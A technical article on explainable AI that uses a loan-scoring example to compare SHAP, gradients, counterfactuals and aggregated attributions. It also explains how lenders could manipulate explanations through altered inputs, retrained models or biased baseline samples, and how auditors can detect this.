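Specificity is how often the rule keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is how often it switches to the second when the second is true. Each is measured on the model where the rule does worst. Ignoring the scores and tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit of what any rule can guarantee.

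The proof works by showing that any attribution score is compatible with any local behaviour. For example, suppose the lender changes the income term so that it falls by a point per thousand euros between incomes of 38 and 42 thousand, from 42 points to 38, and rises by 1.5 points per thousand above that. The term still contributes 40 points at an income of 40 thousand and 50 points at 50 thousand, so SHAP and integrated gradients, with the average applicant as baseline, still give income −10. But another thousand euros now lowers this applicant's score by a point instead of raising it by a point.

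The theorem applies when the family of possible models is rich enough to include bent versions like this one, as is true of neural networks of reasonable size. The feature must also be able to vary around the applicant's value, and the baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The theorem does not apply to linear models, so someone who knows the baseline and has learned from another source that the lender's score is linear can divide −10 by the income gap of −10 and recover the weight of 1. It still applies to the loan example for anyone who doesn't know that the model is linear.

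The value −10 correctly measures the distance from the average applicant under both versions of the income term. The theorem concerns using that number to answer a different question, and it applies to the worst-case model in the family, which a real network may not resemble. Later surveys tend to paraphrase the result loosely, as a proof that SHAP is no better than guessing.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore looked at less extreme cases. For a family of very simple curves with one random coefficient, they proved that the sign of a complete and linear attribution contradicts the slope of the curve between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They tried to tell from the attributions alone whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and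 integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, which makes sense because they describe the model near the case being explained, but on images they too did about as well as guessing.

As a remedy, they propose running the model many times. For a model that has ten features and an output that can't change faster than a known rate, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms.

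A strong reason to put a counterfactual next to an attribution is that a single run of the model can confirm the counterfactual. But a counterfactual covers only one input. With the bent income term, raising income to 62 would still secure the loan, with a score of 56, but raising it only to 42 would lower the score from 28 to 26. Only the formula covers every income, provided the lender actually uses it to decide.

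### Necessity and sufficiency

Counterfactuals can also show whether the features with the largest scores determine the decision. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal and Tan (2020) measure how necessary and how sufficient each feature is. A feature is necessary to the extent that changing it alone can reverse the decision. To estimate this, they search for counterfactuals that change only that feature and record how often the search succeeds. A feature is sufficient to the extent that the decision stands however the other features change. To estimate this, they hold the feature fixed, let the others vary, and record how far the success rate drops compared with a search in which every feature can change.

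Income and employment are both necessary for the loan refusal, but debt is not, because clearing it would not reverse the decision. No single feature is sufficient, since with any one held fixed, changing income or employment could still reverse the decision. Income and employment are sufficient together, because an applicant with an income of 40 and 2 years of employment cannot get this loan at any level of debt. Debt only affects how much the other two would have to rise. The Shapley values don't show this difference, since they are similar for debt (−8) and income (−10).

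Mothilal and Tan tested these measures on three datasets about income and credit, with 200 test cases each. On the German credit data, which has 20 features, changing only one of the top three features from LIME or SHAP reversed the prediction in fewer than half of attempts, and often in fewer than 30%. Changing the features outside the top three reversed it almost every time. Holding any of the top three fixed made hardly any difference, so their sufficiency was close to zero.

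The exception was a dataset from LendingClub, an online lender, that includes the company's own grade for each loan. LIME ranked the grade first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. When the program had to find only one counterfactual, changing LIME's top feature was nearly always enough. Even with this dataset, holding the top feature fixed usually made little difference, and its sufficiency stayed below 20% with a search program that looks for varied counterfactuals.

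The German result is a little unfair to attributions, because it compares one feature with seventeen others that can all change at once. The measured necessity of a single feature also fell when the program had to find several different counterfactuals for the same case. Features with higher attribution scores did generally have higher necessity. But the experiment does show that a feature can rank first without being able to reverse the decision, which is also true in much simpler models.

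Mothilal and Tan also worked in the other direction, scoring each feature by how often it changed across a set of counterfactuals. On the German data, these scores had little correlation with LIME's or SHAP's. The correlations were below 0.25 for the search program that looks for varied counterfactuals. In 98% of cases, the two features this program changed most were the number of existing credits at the bank and the number of dependants, which LIME ranked thirteenth and eighteenth. This may not reveal much about the model, because a program that has to produce varied counterfactuals will change many features, including some that hardly matter.

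### Counterfactuals as the baseline

In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) link Shapley values and counterfactuals more closely. Their method, counterfactual SHAP, computes ordinary Shapley values but uses a set of counterfactuals for the applicant as the baseline. They argue that someone with a new bank account and no mortgage learns little from a comparison with the average customer, who may own a home. A comparison with similar people who were accepted is closer to what a refused applicant wants to know.

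Take the two single changes that would have secured the loan, an income of 62 and employment of 7.5 years, as the baseline. Across these two counterfactuals, the average income is 51, the average employment is 4.75 years, and the debt is 10 in both. The scores are

- income: 1 × (40 − 51) = −11
- years employed: 4 × (2 − 4.75) = −11
- debt: −2 × (10 − 10) = 0

They add up to −22, the gap to the threshold, instead of −30. Debt drops out because neither counterfactual changes it.

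The applicant still can't treat these scores as instructions, because each −11 is half of a remedy that needs the full 22. Earning 11 more would leave the applicant at 39 points. The scores also don't show which way a feature should move, so Albini and colleagues attach an arrow to each score, pointing from the applicant's value towards the average of the counterfactuals. Here the arrows for income and employment both point up.

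The scores also depend on which counterfactuals go into the baseline. Adding a third counterfactual, in which the applicant clears the debt and earns 2 more, changes the scores to −8 for income, −7.3 for employment and −6.7 for debt, so debt's share of the total rises from zero to nearly a third. A lender can therefore keep a feature out of the explanation by leaving out the counterfactuals that change it. Albini and colleagues used the 100 nearest cases with the opposite prediction in their experiments, and a fixed rule like that gives the lender less freedom to choose the counterfactuals.

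Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, worked out when counterfactual SHAP gives the same scores as counting how often each feature changes. Three things have to hold:

1. The Shapley calculation uses the yes-or-no decision, not the score.
2. Each counterfactual has one unit of credit to give, which it splits equally among the features it changes.
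3. Every change is needed, so that putting any of the changed features back to its original value brings back the original decision.

Under these conditions the two sets of scores are identical, whatever program produced the counterfactuals. All three loan counterfactuals meet the last condition. The first gives its whole unit to income and the second to employment. The third splits its unit between income and debt, because neither change is enough alone. The average scores are 1/2 for income, 1/3 for employment and 1/6 for debt by either method.

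The first condition is easy to underestimate. In the third counterfactual, clearing the debt adds 20 points to the score and the extra income adds only 2. Counterfactual SHAP therefore gives debt ten times as much attribution as income for the score but equal attribution for the decision, and both results are correct.

The two methods give different scores when a counterfactual includes an unnecessary change. Suppose it raises income to 62 and employment to 3 years. Counting changes gives each feature half the credit. Counterfactual SHAP on the decision gives income all of it, because the extra year makes no difference with or without the higher income. If the counterfactuals are real people, they will almost always differ from the applicant in unnecessary ways. In tests on three datasets, Albini and colleagues found that removing the unnecessary changes heavily reordered the features when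 they were scored by counting changes. Rank correlations between the scores before and after removal ranged from 0.03 to 0.77, compared with 0.43 to 0.84 for the versions based on SHAP. However, a counterfactual with only the necessary changes may describe a person who is very unlikely to exist.

All of this work connects attributions with counterfactuals. A readable model needs no such link, because anyone can calculate both from it.

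### Averaging several attributions

The case for averaging comes from statistics. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, suppose that a true explanation exists and that every method estimates it with some error. If error means squared distance from the truth, then

error of the average = average error of the methods − average squared distance of the methods from their mean

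The average is therefore never worse than the typical method, and its advantage grows as the methods disagree more. But it can still be worse than the best method. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) derives a similar limit and concludes that aggregating beats using one explanation alone. That conclusion is too strong, because the proven limit is again the methods' average error.

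The assumption that the methods all estimate one true explanation is harder to accept. SHAP and gradient × input, for example, measure different quantities, and averaging can reduce noise only when the estimates are of the same quantity.

#### Results on images

Rieger and Hansen nevertheless got good results with image classifiers by averaging the heatmaps of several methods. They also tried a version that gives less weight to regions where the methods disagree. To test a heatmap, they removed the regions it ranked highest and measured how fast the classifier's output fell. On five networks, the plain average scored at least as well as the best single method. It scored 81.1 against 77.8 on one network and tied at 80.9 on another. On simpler images, such as handwritten digits, averaging gave little or no advantage over the best method.

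They also tested an attack that makes tiny changes to an image so that its heatmap resembles another image's. The attack raised the correlation with the target heatmap by 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods, but by only 0.54 for an average of three methods, even though the attacker knew which methods were averaged. The attacker could not alter the network, however, and a lender that wants a misleading explanation can alter its own model, so an auditor cannot rely much on this result.

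Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, replaced the plain average with a weighted one:

combined explanation = ω₁φ¹ + ω₂φ² + … + ωₖφᵏ

Here φ¹ to φᵏ are the attributions from k methods, and the weights ω are non-negative and sum to 1. A program picks new weights for every prediction to minimise instability, infidelity or both. Instability is how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Infidelity is the squared difference between the change in output predicted from the attributions and the actual change.

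The weights were chosen using 50 trial changes to the input and tested on 200 new ones. Weights chosen for stability gave more stable explanations than any single method on all five networks in the test, and weights chosen for fidelity gave the lowest infidelity on all five networks in a second test. The plain average did much worse and was less stable than the best single method on four of the five networks.

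Weights chosen for fidelity alone, however, gave less stable explanations than the plain average on four of the five networks, so someone has to decide whether fidelity or stability matters more. Decker and colleagues also acknowledge that a weakness shared by all the methods can carry over into the combination. The optimal weight for a single method often ranged from near 0 to near 1 across images, so in some cases the program is closer to choosing a method than to combining several. This can happen in the loan example because infidelity measures only how well scores predict responses to changes, and the unscaled gradient, 1, 4 and −2, predicts every change in the score exactly. Choosing weights for fidelity would therefore give the gradient all the weight and the Shapley values none, although nothing is wrong with the Shapley values.

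#### Results on tabular data

Bhatt and colleagues averaged explanations over people instead of methods. They explained each case with the average of its nearest neighbours' Shapley values, giving closer neighbours more weight. This lowered average sensitivity, their measure of how much explanations differ between similar cases, from 0.16 to 0.07 on a dataset about income and from 0.47 to 0.31 on intensive-care records, because similar cases share most of their neighbours. But the refused applicant would get an explanation built from other people's scores, and its values might not add up to the applicant's own gap of 30 points.

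Averages can also be harder to read. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two explanations, (−1, 0) and (0, 1), of a model with two features. Each credits a single feature, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), spreads the credit over both. On the intensive-care records, the neighbour-based explanations spread the credit over more features than the originals.

Stability alone is a weak recommendation anyway. A lender that sent every applicant the same three scores would have perfectly stable explanations.

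In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network, a random forest (a collection of decision trees) and a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same data, explained each with its own method, and averaged the three explanations. They measured robustness as the average rank correlation between the explanation of a case and the explanations of slightly altered copies, on a scale where 100 is best.

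| Dataset | Best single model | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 88.67 | 74.58 |
| Bank marketing | 78.74 | 65.75 |
| Home-equity credit | 84.23 | 77.92 |
| Cancer | 98.40 | 84.93 |
| White wine | 92.96 | 66.74 |

The average was less robust than the best single model on all five datasets, and on the wine data it was barely more robust than the worst, which scored 66.60. Vascotto and colleagues expected something like this, having stated in an earlier paper, *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024), that an aggregate can be no more robust than its most robust component. Decker and colleagues' weighted averages were more stable than any of their components, so this limit does not hold for every measure. Decker and colleagues measured distances between scores and chose their weights to reduce those distances, while this study compared rankings and weighted the three models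 equally.

They also point out that large scores with opposite signs can cancel out. If two models give a feature the score v and the third gives it −2v, the average is zero, so the feature appears unimportant even though it mattered to all three models. A more basic objection applies to explaining a single decision. If the lender used the neural network to refuse the loan, the random forest had no part in the refusal, and averaging in its explanation makes the result less relevant, however robust it is.

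### How an average can mislead

The loan shows what goes wrong when the explanations answer different questions. SHAP gives −10, −12 and −8 for income, employment and debt, and gradient × input gives 40, 8 and −20. The second set is larger, so an analyst may want to scale both before averaging them. Ignoring signs, the scores in the first set total 30 and those in the second total 68. Dividing each set by its total and averaging gives

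- income: (−0.33 + 0.59) / 2 = 0.13
- years employed: (−0.40 + 0.12) / 2 = −0.14
- debt: (−0.27 − 0.29) / 2 = −0.28

Debt now comes first by a wide margin, although SHAP ranked it last, gradient × input ranked it second, and clearing it would not secure the loan. It comes first because it is the only feature whose scores have the same sign in both sets, so they add up while the other features' scores cancel. Income ends up with a small positive score, as if it had helped this applicant, but earning more is one of the two single changes that would have reversed the refusal.

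Giving less weight to features on which the methods disagree, as in Rieger and Hansen's second version, would increase debt's lead. The two scaled scores for debt are almost equal only by coincidence, because one is a share of the distance from the average applicant and the other is a share of the distance from zero.

Other ways of averaging the same two explanations give different results. *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version that converts scores into ranks and averages the ranks, and others that give more weight to explanation methods that agree with the rest. Only the simple version is relevant here, because two methods always agree with each other equally.

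| How the two explanations are combined | Income | Years | Debt | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale, then average | 0.13 | −0.14 | −0.28 | Debt |
| Average the points without scaling | 15 | −2 | −14 | Income |
| Average the ranks by size (1 is highest) | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Income |

Debt is first, second or last depending on a processing step that most readers would never hear about.

For a linear model, the unscaled average (15, −2 and −14) is exactly the attribution for a baseline halfway between the average applicant and a person with no income, employment or debt. Scaling changes the weights to about 69% on the average applicant and 31% on the other person. The combined scores are then proportional to the attribution for a baseline of someone who earns 34.7, has worked for 3.5 years and owes 4.2. That person would score about 40, so the lender would refuse them too. Nobody would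 choose this baseline on purpose, and the next applicant would get a different one because the weights depend on the size of each applicant's own scores.

Averaging makes sense for repeated runs of one method with the same settings, such as LIME with ten random seeds, because the runs estimate the same quantity and their differences are noise.

### A procedure for one case file

A lender that documents a decision, or an auditor who reconstructs one, can follow five steps.

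1. **Write down the questions and settings before computing anything.** For each explanation, record whether it concerns the score or the decision, the baseline, how the method fills in absent features, and the number of samples. For counterfactuals, record which features may change, within what limits, and how the search measures distance. Anyone who chooses these after seeing the results can pick the most convenient explanation, and nothing in the file would show it.
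2. **Identify the model that made the decision.** Record its version, the exact input and the output, here 28 points and a refusal. If the file contains a formula, record whether the lender decides with it or only uses it to describe another model.
3. **Compute each kind of explanation separately and label it with its question.** "Why did this applicant score lower than the average applicant?" goes above −10, −12 and −8. "Which single changes would have secured the loan?" goes above an income of 62 and employment of 7.5 years, with a note that no reduction in debt is enough.
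4. **Turn each explanation into predictions and run them on the model.** Include small changes and near misses as well as the changes that the explanation mentions.
5. **Report whatever conflicts remain, with their cause if it is known.** Don't average them away.

The choice of tests in the fourth step matters a good deal. Suppose the lender publishes the linear formula but actually uses the bent income term. These are the scores that an auditor would predict from the formula, and the scores that the model would return:

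| Change to the application | Predicted from the formula | Returned by the bent model |
|---|---|---|
| Employment of 5 years | 40 | 40 |
| Debt of 0 | 48, refused | 48, refused |
| Income of 50 | 38 | 38 |
| Income of 62 | 50, approved | 56, approved |
| Income of 61 | 49, refused | 54.5, approved |
| Income of 41 | 29 | 27 |

The first three rows test the Shapley values for employment and income and the claim about debt, and the bent model passes all three. The model also passes the test at an income of 62 if the auditor can see only decisions. The near miss at 61 exposes it, because the application should be rejected there but isn't. If the auditor can see scores, the small raise to 41 also exposes the model, because the score moves the wrong way.

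A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, so a single change is not a fair test of it when features interact. With three features and one baseline applicant, the auditor can run every combination and recompute the values. If there are many features, the auditor can still check that the scores add up to the right total and run a random sample of combinations.

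Some explanations seem to conflict only because they answer different questions. For example, debt has a score of −8, yet clearing it would not have secured the loan. The file should state both facts, because an applicant who is thinking of paying off the debt with their savings needs to know the second. But no choice of baseline or question can explain the result at an income of 61, so the file should record that the published formula does not describe the model that refused the loan.

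## Checking feature attributions for manipulation

A feature attribution depends on the input, the model and the baseline data, and the lender usually controls all three. Changing any of them can change the scores while the decision stays the same. The explanation software may contain no error and the scores may still mislead, so an auditor has to check what went into the calculation as well as the arithmetic. (A lender can also publish a surrogate model that looks fairer than the real one, which is the kind of fairwashing that *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) examines.)

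### Altered inputs

Two almost identical inputs with almost identical outputs can have very different attributions. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, changed photographs too slightly for a person to notice. The network still gave each photograph the same label, with about the same confidence, but the attributions could move to another part of the picture, in one case from a truck to the cloud above it.

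Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered photographs to produce explanations chosen in advance. For example, they made the attribution for a photograph of a dog match that of a cat. They tested six attribution methods on 100 photographs each. The network's label never changed, and its output typically moved by about 0.001.

The bent income term from the previous section, which falls up to an income of 42 and rises after that, has the same weakness on a small scale. If the refused applicant's income rose from 41.9 to 42.1, the score would rise only from 26.1 to 26.15, but the gradient for income would change from −1 to +1.5. The Shapley value for income would hardly change, from −11.9 to −11.85. Ghorbani and colleagues similarly found that integrated gradients, which also covers the whole distance from a baseline, was the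 hardest of their three attribution methods to manipulate.

#### Curvature

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the problem geometrically. Think of all the inputs that receive the same output as a surface, like a contour line on a map. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface. Where the surface is flat, moving along it leaves the gradient unchanged. Where it bends sharply, a short step can turn the gradient a long way, although the output stays the same. They proved this limit on the change:

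‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ |λ| × d(p, q) ≤ β × C × d(p, q)

Here p and q are two nearby inputs with the same output, d is the distance between them along the surface, and λ is the sharpest curvature in the area. The function h is the gradient scaled to a length of 1, so only its direction counts. If the curvature is 2, a step of 0.1 can change the explanation by at most 0.2. If the curvature is 20, the limit for the same step is 2. Two directions can't differ by more than that even when they are opposite, so the bound doesn't exclude any change. The original loan formula has no curvature, so changing the input can't alter its gradient of 1, 4 and −2.

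The other two symbols concern the network's design. Many networks consist of units that return zero for a negative input and return a positive input unchanged, which leaves sharp corners like the one at an income of 42. Dombrowski and colleagues replace these units with a rounded version,

(1/β) × log(1 + e^(βx))

where a smaller β gives a rounder corner. C is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The bound holds for networks made of rounded units, so reducing β limits how far anyone can move the explanation.

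The rounded network is used only to compute the explanation, and the original network still makes the prediction. Setting β to about 1 recovered the explanations that photographs had before they were manipulated. This method takes no more computation than an ordinary gradient, while SmoothGrad gives similar protection but typically takes 10 to 50 times as much. Someone who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed explanation directly, but Dombrowski and colleagues found this much harder.

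Smoothing makes the explanation less exact. Rounding off the corner at 42 with a β of 1 changes the income gradient from −1 to about 0.19 at 41.9, and from 1.5 to about 0.31 at 42.1. The explanations now agree, but the gradient at 41.9 has the wrong sign for anyone who wants to know what a very small raise would do.

#### Checking the input

An explanation that changes easily is not evidence of tampering. When Ghorbani and colleagues added random noise to photographs, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000. They also point out that the attribution methods are not broken, because each explanation correctly describes the network at its own input. The explanations change because the network's sensitivity changes quickly as the input changes.

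An auditor should therefore get the original input from someone other than the lender, such as the applicant, and compare it with the input on file. It also helps to explain a few dozen slightly altered copies of the input. If those explanations vary widely, nobody should rely on any one of them, whether or not someone has interfered. If they resemble each other but not the lender's explanation, the auditor should look more closely at the exact input on file.

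This kind of manipulation is probably a smaller worry for loans than for photographs. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the danger grows with the number of inputs, since many tiny changes add up, and they found smaller images more robust. A loan application may have only 20 features, and the applicant knows most of the values.

### Altered models

A lender that alters its model can affect every explanation at once. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained three image networks to give misleading attributions. The misleading attributions carried over to the whole validation set, while accuracy fell by only about 2%, or about 1% when a correct answer anywhere in the network's top five guesses counted. They also retrained a model that predicts people's incomes. Race and sex had scored highly in the original model's explanations,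 but retraining hid both and left accuracy essentially the same.

When a network was retrained so that one attribution method gave misleading explanations, other methods gave misleading explanations too. An auditor who checks one gradient-based method against another may therefore get a second misleading explanation.

#### Why accuracy tests miss the change

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain why accuracy tests can't detect such a model. Real cases make up a small part of all possible inputs. Training and testing cover the model's behavior on those cases, but a gradient also depends on how the output would change if the input changed in ways that never occur in practice.

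Suppose the lender also records each applicant's tax, which is always exactly 40% of income. These two formulas give every real applicant the same score:

score = income + 4 × years employed − 2 × debt

score = 2.5 × tax + 4 × years employed − 2 × debt

The first formula has a gradient of 1 for income and 0 for tax, and the second has 0 for income and 2.5 for tax. SHAP, with the average applicant as baseline and features replaced independently, attributes the −10 to income under the first formula and to tax under the second. Testing on real applicants can't distinguish the formulas, because their outputs differ only for people who pay a different rate of tax from those applicants.

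Anders and colleagues use the same relationship to show how a bank could hide discrimination. Their invented model relies mostly on gender. In the manipulated version, income and tax have very large weights with opposite signs, so their effects cancel out for every real applicant. Gender matters as much as before but looks trivial next to the two financial features. An auditor can expose this particular trick by adding up the scores of features that always move together, because the combined score for income and tax is small.

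They also proved that, for any model and any target explanation, another model exists that behaves identically on real data and has nearly the target explanation. After suitable scaling, the mean squared difference from the target is at most d/D, where D is the number of features and d is the number of independent directions in which real cases vary. For photographs, researchers believe d is far smaller than D. The three original loan features can vary independently, so d/D is 1 and the theorem does not guarantee an explanation close to the target.

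The theorem by Anders and colleagues covers only the gradient, gradient × input and one related method, and they go on to propose a more robust alternative. Their experiments go slightly further than the theorem. A single manipulated image network misled integrated gradients as well as the gradient and gradient × input, and its accuracy changed by about 0.2%. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* is therefore too broad in saying the result shows that no axiomatic method applied after training can reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones.

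Anders and colleagues instead keep only the part of the gradient in directions along which real cases vary. Their method gives 0.86 for income and 0.34 for tax with both loan formulas, so changing the formula no longer changes the explanation. The auditor first has to estimate those directions from data. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, this took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and Anders and colleagues say it requires heavy computation and is challenging for larger images.

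The method also can't show whether the formula uses income or tax. That may not matter for these two features, but it would matter a lot if they were gender and a job title that almost always goes with it.

#### Artificial inputs in LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP can query the model on inputs much further from real cases than a gradient does. One example is the 19-year-old with 15 years of employment from the first section. The lender's model could give any output for this made-up person without affecting real applicants, but that output would still count towards the explanation.

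In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) tested how much damage this can do. They built models that used only race or gender to decide real cases but used harmless features to respond to artificial inputs. In the table, "misled" means that a harmless feature ranked first in the explanation.

| Dataset | Cases | Sensitive feature | LIME misled | SHAP misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
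| COMPAS | 6,172 | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | White share of population | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Gender | 91% | 85% |

SHAP did somewhat better when the models used two harmless features together, but the manipulation still succeeded in 67% of cases on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime. It also worked when Slack and colleagues changed the size of LIME's neighbourhood or the number of typical cases in SHAP's baseline. Using a baseline of zeros made SHAP's results worse.

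The models built to mislead SHAP gave the same decision as the openly biased model in only 75% to 91% of real cases, compared with 100% for the models built to mislead LIME. These models decided by race or gender alone, so an auditor could have caught them without an attribution, by comparing the decisions for each group. A lender that gave gender a modest weight among 20 other features would be harder to catch this way.

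Later work has confirmed the weakness. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the COMPAS experiment, mostly with the original code, and got nearly identical results. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (August 2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, reported ten experiments with the same kind of manipulation on credit and criminal-justice data. In nine of them, LIME and SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first in at most 5% of cases. In the tenth, they still ranked a decoy feature first more often than the sensitive one.

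#### More realistic inputs

The most direct remedy is to make the artificial inputs more realistic. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) reviews three methods that do this and reduce the effect of the manipulation. NeighborhoodSHAP compares each case with similar real cases, but it is unclear whether its explanations are otherwise as good as SHAP's. CLIME, a version of LIME, needs an expert to write rules about which combinations are possible, and works only with discrete data. EMaP alters inputs in directions that better preserve the shape of the real data.

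#### Looking for suspicious answers

Carmichael and Scheirer check whether the model treats artificial inputs differently from real ones. Their program compares each output with the outputs for the most similar real cases. For example, if a lender refuses an applicant but approved most of the most similar real applicants, the program marks the refusal as unlikely. A suspicion score measures how much less likely the outputs are for artificial inputs than for real cases.

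They tested this on the same three datasets that Slack and colleagues used. With SHAP's artificial inputs, suspicion scores ranged from −0.05 to 0.00 for honest models and from 0.12 to 0.25 for manipulated ones. With LIME's, they ranged from 0.07 to 0.11 for honest models and from 0.12 to 0.30 for manipulated ones. For each method, a cut-off can therefore separate all the manipulated models from the honest ones, but for LIME it has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12. Three honest models are too few to show that this narrow gap would hold elsewhere.

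The program can also replace suspicious inputs before LIME or SHAP computes an explanation. One measure scores how well an explanation ranks the features that the model really uses. One manipulation of the COMPAS model lowered LIME's score from 0.31 to 0.10, and filtering restored it to 0.31. SHAP's score fell from 0.29 to 0.24 and recovered only to 0.26.

The auditor needs realistic cases for comparison, which can be expensive to collect, although a tenth of the COMPAS data worked almost as well as the full set. The main burden is the number of queries, because the suspicion score became steady only with more than about 1,000 altered inputs, and that many strange applications may alert the lender to the audit. Carmichael and Scheirer also did not test models that mislead only some of the time.

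A high suspicion score does not prove intent either. An honest model can behave oddly on artificial inputs because its training data contained none, which would explain why honest models scored as high as 0.11 with LIME.

#### Combining LIME and SHAP

Chauhan and colleagues tried a hybrid that multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The manipulation works only if the model can recognise artificial inputs, so they varied how well it did this, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The hybrid's explanations stayed more than 80% accurate until recognition reached about 0.75, then gradually got worse. LIME alone began to fail sharply at about the same point, so the hybrid's main advantage over LIME is its slower decline. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the hybrid against a model designed to mislead it.

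Multiplying LIME and SHAP values has a more basic flaw as an explanation, because the product can have a misleading sign. The stated reason for multiplying is that SHAP values lie between 0 and 1, but they can be negative. For the loan, LIME's slopes are 1, 4 and −2 and the Shapley values are −10, −12 and −8, so the products are −10, −48 and 16. Debt's product is positive, although debt counted against the applicant and more of it would lower the applicant's score further.

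#### Explaining without new queries

Rule of Thumb, the method that Rawal and colleagues propose, avoids artificial inputs altogether. It uses only decisions that the system has already made about real cases, and fits one formula to all of them:

output ≈ F(f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + G)

G is the best guess about the output for someone who knows nothing about the case. Each f is a feature score, which shows how much that feature's value should change the guess. If the output is a yes-or-no decision, F turns the total into a probability. During fitting, the program repeatedly hides random features, so the formula has to work as well as possible with the features that remain.

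In each of the ten experiments on manipulated models, Rule of Thumb ranked the sensitive feature first in more than 89% of cases, and in six of the experiments it did so in every case. The test suited the method well because these models decided real cases by the sensitive feature alone, so the feature that best predicted the decision was also the one that determined it.

A feature can predict a model's output without the model using it, as in the earlier example of a model that returns x₁ when x₂ always equals x₁. For the case (1, 1), if the program hides each feature half the time and minimises squared error, Rule of Thumb gives both features a score of two thirds, although the model ignores x₂. As with conditioning, this could cause a false alarm about a feature such as age. The formula also adds up separate effects, so it can miss a rule that depends on a combination of features. For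 example, if a model outputs yes when exactly one of two unrelated conditions holds, and each holds half the time, both score zero because neither predicts the output by itself.

Rule of Thumb is most useful when the auditor can't query the system. In that case, auditors usually train a mimic, a model that imitates the system, and explain the mimic instead. Rawal and colleagues tried this with data from an earlier audit of Amazon's product recommendations. Several mimics predicted the recommendations about equally well, with accuracies from 0.69 to 0.72, but their SHAP explanations ranked the features differently, so a company could dispute any finding by pointing to another mimic. Rule of Thumb needs no mimic, and it identified "sold by Amazon" as an important feature, which the mimic-based explanations had missed.

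Rule of Thumb is also fast when there are many decisions to explain. By default, SHAP needs 500 queries for each explanation and LIME needs 5,000. In a test on court cases with a language model, the first Rule of Thumb explanation took 1,160 seconds and each further one took less than a tenth of a millisecond, while SHAP averaged 1,320 seconds per explanation. But Rule of Thumb depends on the records it learns from, so a lender that chooses which past decisions to hand over can still influence the result.

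### Altered baseline data

SHAP similarly depends on its baseline data. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) studied a company whose model gives one group better results than another. The company says that legitimate differences between the groups explain the gap, and an auditor uses SHAP to divide the gap among the features. For privacy reasons, the company sends the auditor only a sample of cases from each group. The auditor already has the model's outputs for every case and uses statistical tests to check that the outputs in each sample look randomly selected.

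In 46 experiments with samples of 200, the company's choice of cases reduced the sensitive feature's score by a median of about 90% on COMPAS and a bank-marketing dataset, and about 50% on an income dataset and a crime dataset. The auditor consistently failed to detect the manipulation. The auditor's tests worked as intended, with false alarms in no more than 5% of honest samples, but they used only the model's outputs.

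Different groups of people can produce the same outputs for different reasons, and this is also a problem when explaining a single decision. Suppose the lender replaces the average applicant with another baseline that also scores 58:

| Feature | Average applicant | Shapley value | Other baseline | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50 | −10 | 58 | −18 |
| Years employed | 5 | −12 | 2 | 0 |
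| Debt | 6 | −8 | 4 | −12 |
| Total | 58 points | −30 | 58 points | −30 |

Employment's score has fallen from the largest to zero. The model, the applicant and the 30-point gap are the same, so no test of the outputs would show the change. Comparing the feature values would show it, because the average applicant has worked for 5 years and the people in the new baseline have worked for only 2.

An auditor can't detect manipulation by repeating the lender's calculation, because standard SHAP software run on the lender's sample will produce the same scores. The auditor may even take the match as confirmation. Sarpong and Commey trace manipulation and several other failures of attributions to choices that users rarely see, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those choices. The auditor would learn from such a checklist which baseline the lender claims to have used, but not whether a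 "random sample of 200 applicants" was actually random.

#### Drawing a new sample

The auditor can instead choose the 200 cases at random. In the audit that Laberge and colleagues describe, the auditor already has a list of outputs, and could pick entries from it and ask for the matching records. The company would reveal no more records than if it chose the cases itself. The auditor should also run each record through the model to confirm that it gives the listed output, though a company willing to invent records could still pass that check.

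New samples also show how much the scores vary by chance. Suppose years of employment have a standard deviation of 4 across all applicants. The average for a random sample of 200 applicants then has a standard error of 4/√200, or about 0.28 years. Each year is worth 4 points, so about 95% of random samples would give employment a Shapley value between −14.3 and −9.7. A value of −11 or −13 would be normal, but a value of 0 is more than ten standard errors away and can't plausibly be due to chance.

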